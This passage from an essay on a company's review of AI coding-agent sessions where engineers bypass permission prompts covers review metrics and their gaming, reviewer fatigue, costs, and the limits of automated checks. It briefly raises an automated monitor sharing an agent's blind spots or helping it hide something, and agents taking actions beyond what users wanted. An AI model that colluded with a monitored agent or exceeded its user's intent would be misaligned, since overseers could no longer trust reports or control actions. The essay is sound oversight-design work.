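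The company could limit the backlog by allowing bypasses only when reviews are up to date. For example, if any flagged session has waited more than two working days, engineers could no longer turn prompts off for convenience until the reviewers catch up. A milder version would cap the number of bypassed sessions. With 10% false alarms, four hours of review a day would cover about 120 sessions.

No published account seems to describe a team that suspended override rights because reviews were late, so the idea is untested. The nearest precedent is in aviation. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they notice too few planted threats. AWS advises teams to monitor the length of the approval queue and fall back on a safe default when reviewers are unavailable.

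Suspending engineers' override rights could go wrong in at least two ways. A total ban would block overrides needed in real emergencies, so break-glass access has to remain available. Engineers who want their rights back may also press reviewers to clear the queue without reading it, so the company should restore those rights only when the queue is short and reviewers are still catching the planted tests.

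### Four measures to publish inside the team

The company can track its progress with four numbers. The table covers 30 days with 2% false alarms, and its values for waiting time, tests caught and changes made are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Result | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Bypassed sessions that a person reviewed ÷ all bypassed sessions | 8% | Mark entries reviewed without reading them, or grant standing permissions so that fewer sessions count as bypassed |
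| Time to first reading | Time from the end of a session until a person first opens its trail | Median 5 hours | Open trails and close them again, or leave unread ones out of the calculation |
| Test entries caught | Planted tests that reviewers reported ÷ tests planted in their queue | 80% | Plant easy tests, warn colleagues, or report nearly everything as a problem |
| Reviews that led to a change | Reviews after which somebody changed a check or permission ÷ all reviews | 2% | Make trivial changes, or split one change into several |

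The company should report coverage separately for each kind of session, because a single figure would hide a missed serious session among hundreds of routine ones. Reviewers should read all flagged sessions and all those with serious actions, but only about 4% of the rest, so overall coverage of 8% can look poor even when they have read everything they should. Software shouldn't count as a reviewer, since it would put coverage at 100% on the first day. The company should also publish the number of standing permissions alongside coverage, so that everyone can see whether engineers are replacing overrides with standing permissions.

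Time to first reading applies only to sessions selected for review, and it has to include those nobody has opened yet. If reviewers open nine selected trails within an hour and never open the tenth, the median is under an hour, however serious the events in the tenth were. Also publishing the age of the oldest unread trail shows how long it has been waiting.

Along with the test score, the company should publish how often reviewers wrongly report harmless sessions, because a reviewer who reports every session as harmful will catch every test. Somebody outside the review team should write the tests.

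If few reviews lead to a change, that may only mean that the checks already work well, so a team shouldn't aim for a particular share. If a manager demanded that 10% of reviews lead to a change, the team would make many pointless changes, some of which might weaken a useful check. When each change is linked to the session that prompted it, colleagues can judge whether it was worth making.

### Objections

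Reviewers who read action trails see what their colleagues typed, including mistakes and perhaps private data. Monitoring can reach further than staff expect. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that combines personnel data with patient-record activity to find employees who opened the records of coworkers, relatives or neighbours. The company can hide the engineer's name until a reviewer has a question, keep individual counts out of performance reviews and let engineers contest a verdict. Some intrusion remains because a random sample mostly picks people who did nothing wrong. The company should therefore tell engineers in advance what reviewers can see.

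Reviewer fatigue is a more serious problem when false alarms are common, because reviewers are also more likely to miss real problems when those are rare (the low-prevalence effect). With a 10% false alarm rate, only 1.8% of the company's flagged sessions are real problems. Planted tests and short shifts should help, but reducing false alarms would help more, because reviewers would also have less to read.

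Reviewers spend more than three hours a day reading flagged sessions. If they recognise 80% of the harm that the software flags, they confirm about one serious case every three days, which takes roughly nine hours of work per case. This is worthwhile if finding a serious case early usually saves more than nine hours of repairs. But the assumed rate of harm may be wrong. If only one session in 5,000 contained serious harm, each case would take nearly 90 hours to find, and the company should probably reduce the reading. The automated reader is a smaller expense. At 27,800 tokens a session and an assumed $5 per million tokens, reading all 250 sessions once costs about $35 a day.

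An automated reader may also share the agent's blind spots, or even help it hide something. A commenter raised this worry under *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI researcher. The researcher agreed it was a concern and said OpenAI checks every trail several times with different monitors, including older models. Planted tests can measure the blind spots a team thinks of, and the random sample gives the team some chance of finding the others.

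People should also be careful with the software's explanation of a failure. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed multi-agent tasks in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the step the software flags could easily miss the real problem.

Blocking dangerous actions should come before reviews where it works, and some engineers would rather skip the reviews altogether. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, the automatic check in Claude Code missed 17% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones in Anthropic's own tests. If the company used such a check in every session, and each harmful session depended on one bad action, harmful sessions would fall from 15 a month to between two and three. Reviews can't achieve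 the same reduction because they begin after the action.

But at 300 actions per session, the check would also block about 300 harmless actions a day across the company, and some engineers would look for a way to turn it off. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from other systems, avoids many of these interruptions, but Anthropic calls it high-maintenance because somebody has to configure each new capability. The company can use reviews to find out which blocks people bypass for good reason and which harmful actions still get through.

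*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review faster than people can. It would keep people for high-stakes matters, such as security-critical parts of regulated systems and changes that depend on requirements no agent has access to. The company's plan is similar, since software reads every bypassed session and people read about one in 12. Many overrides would still go to people under the paper's proposal, because only a person may know whether the emergency was real or who agreed to the risk.
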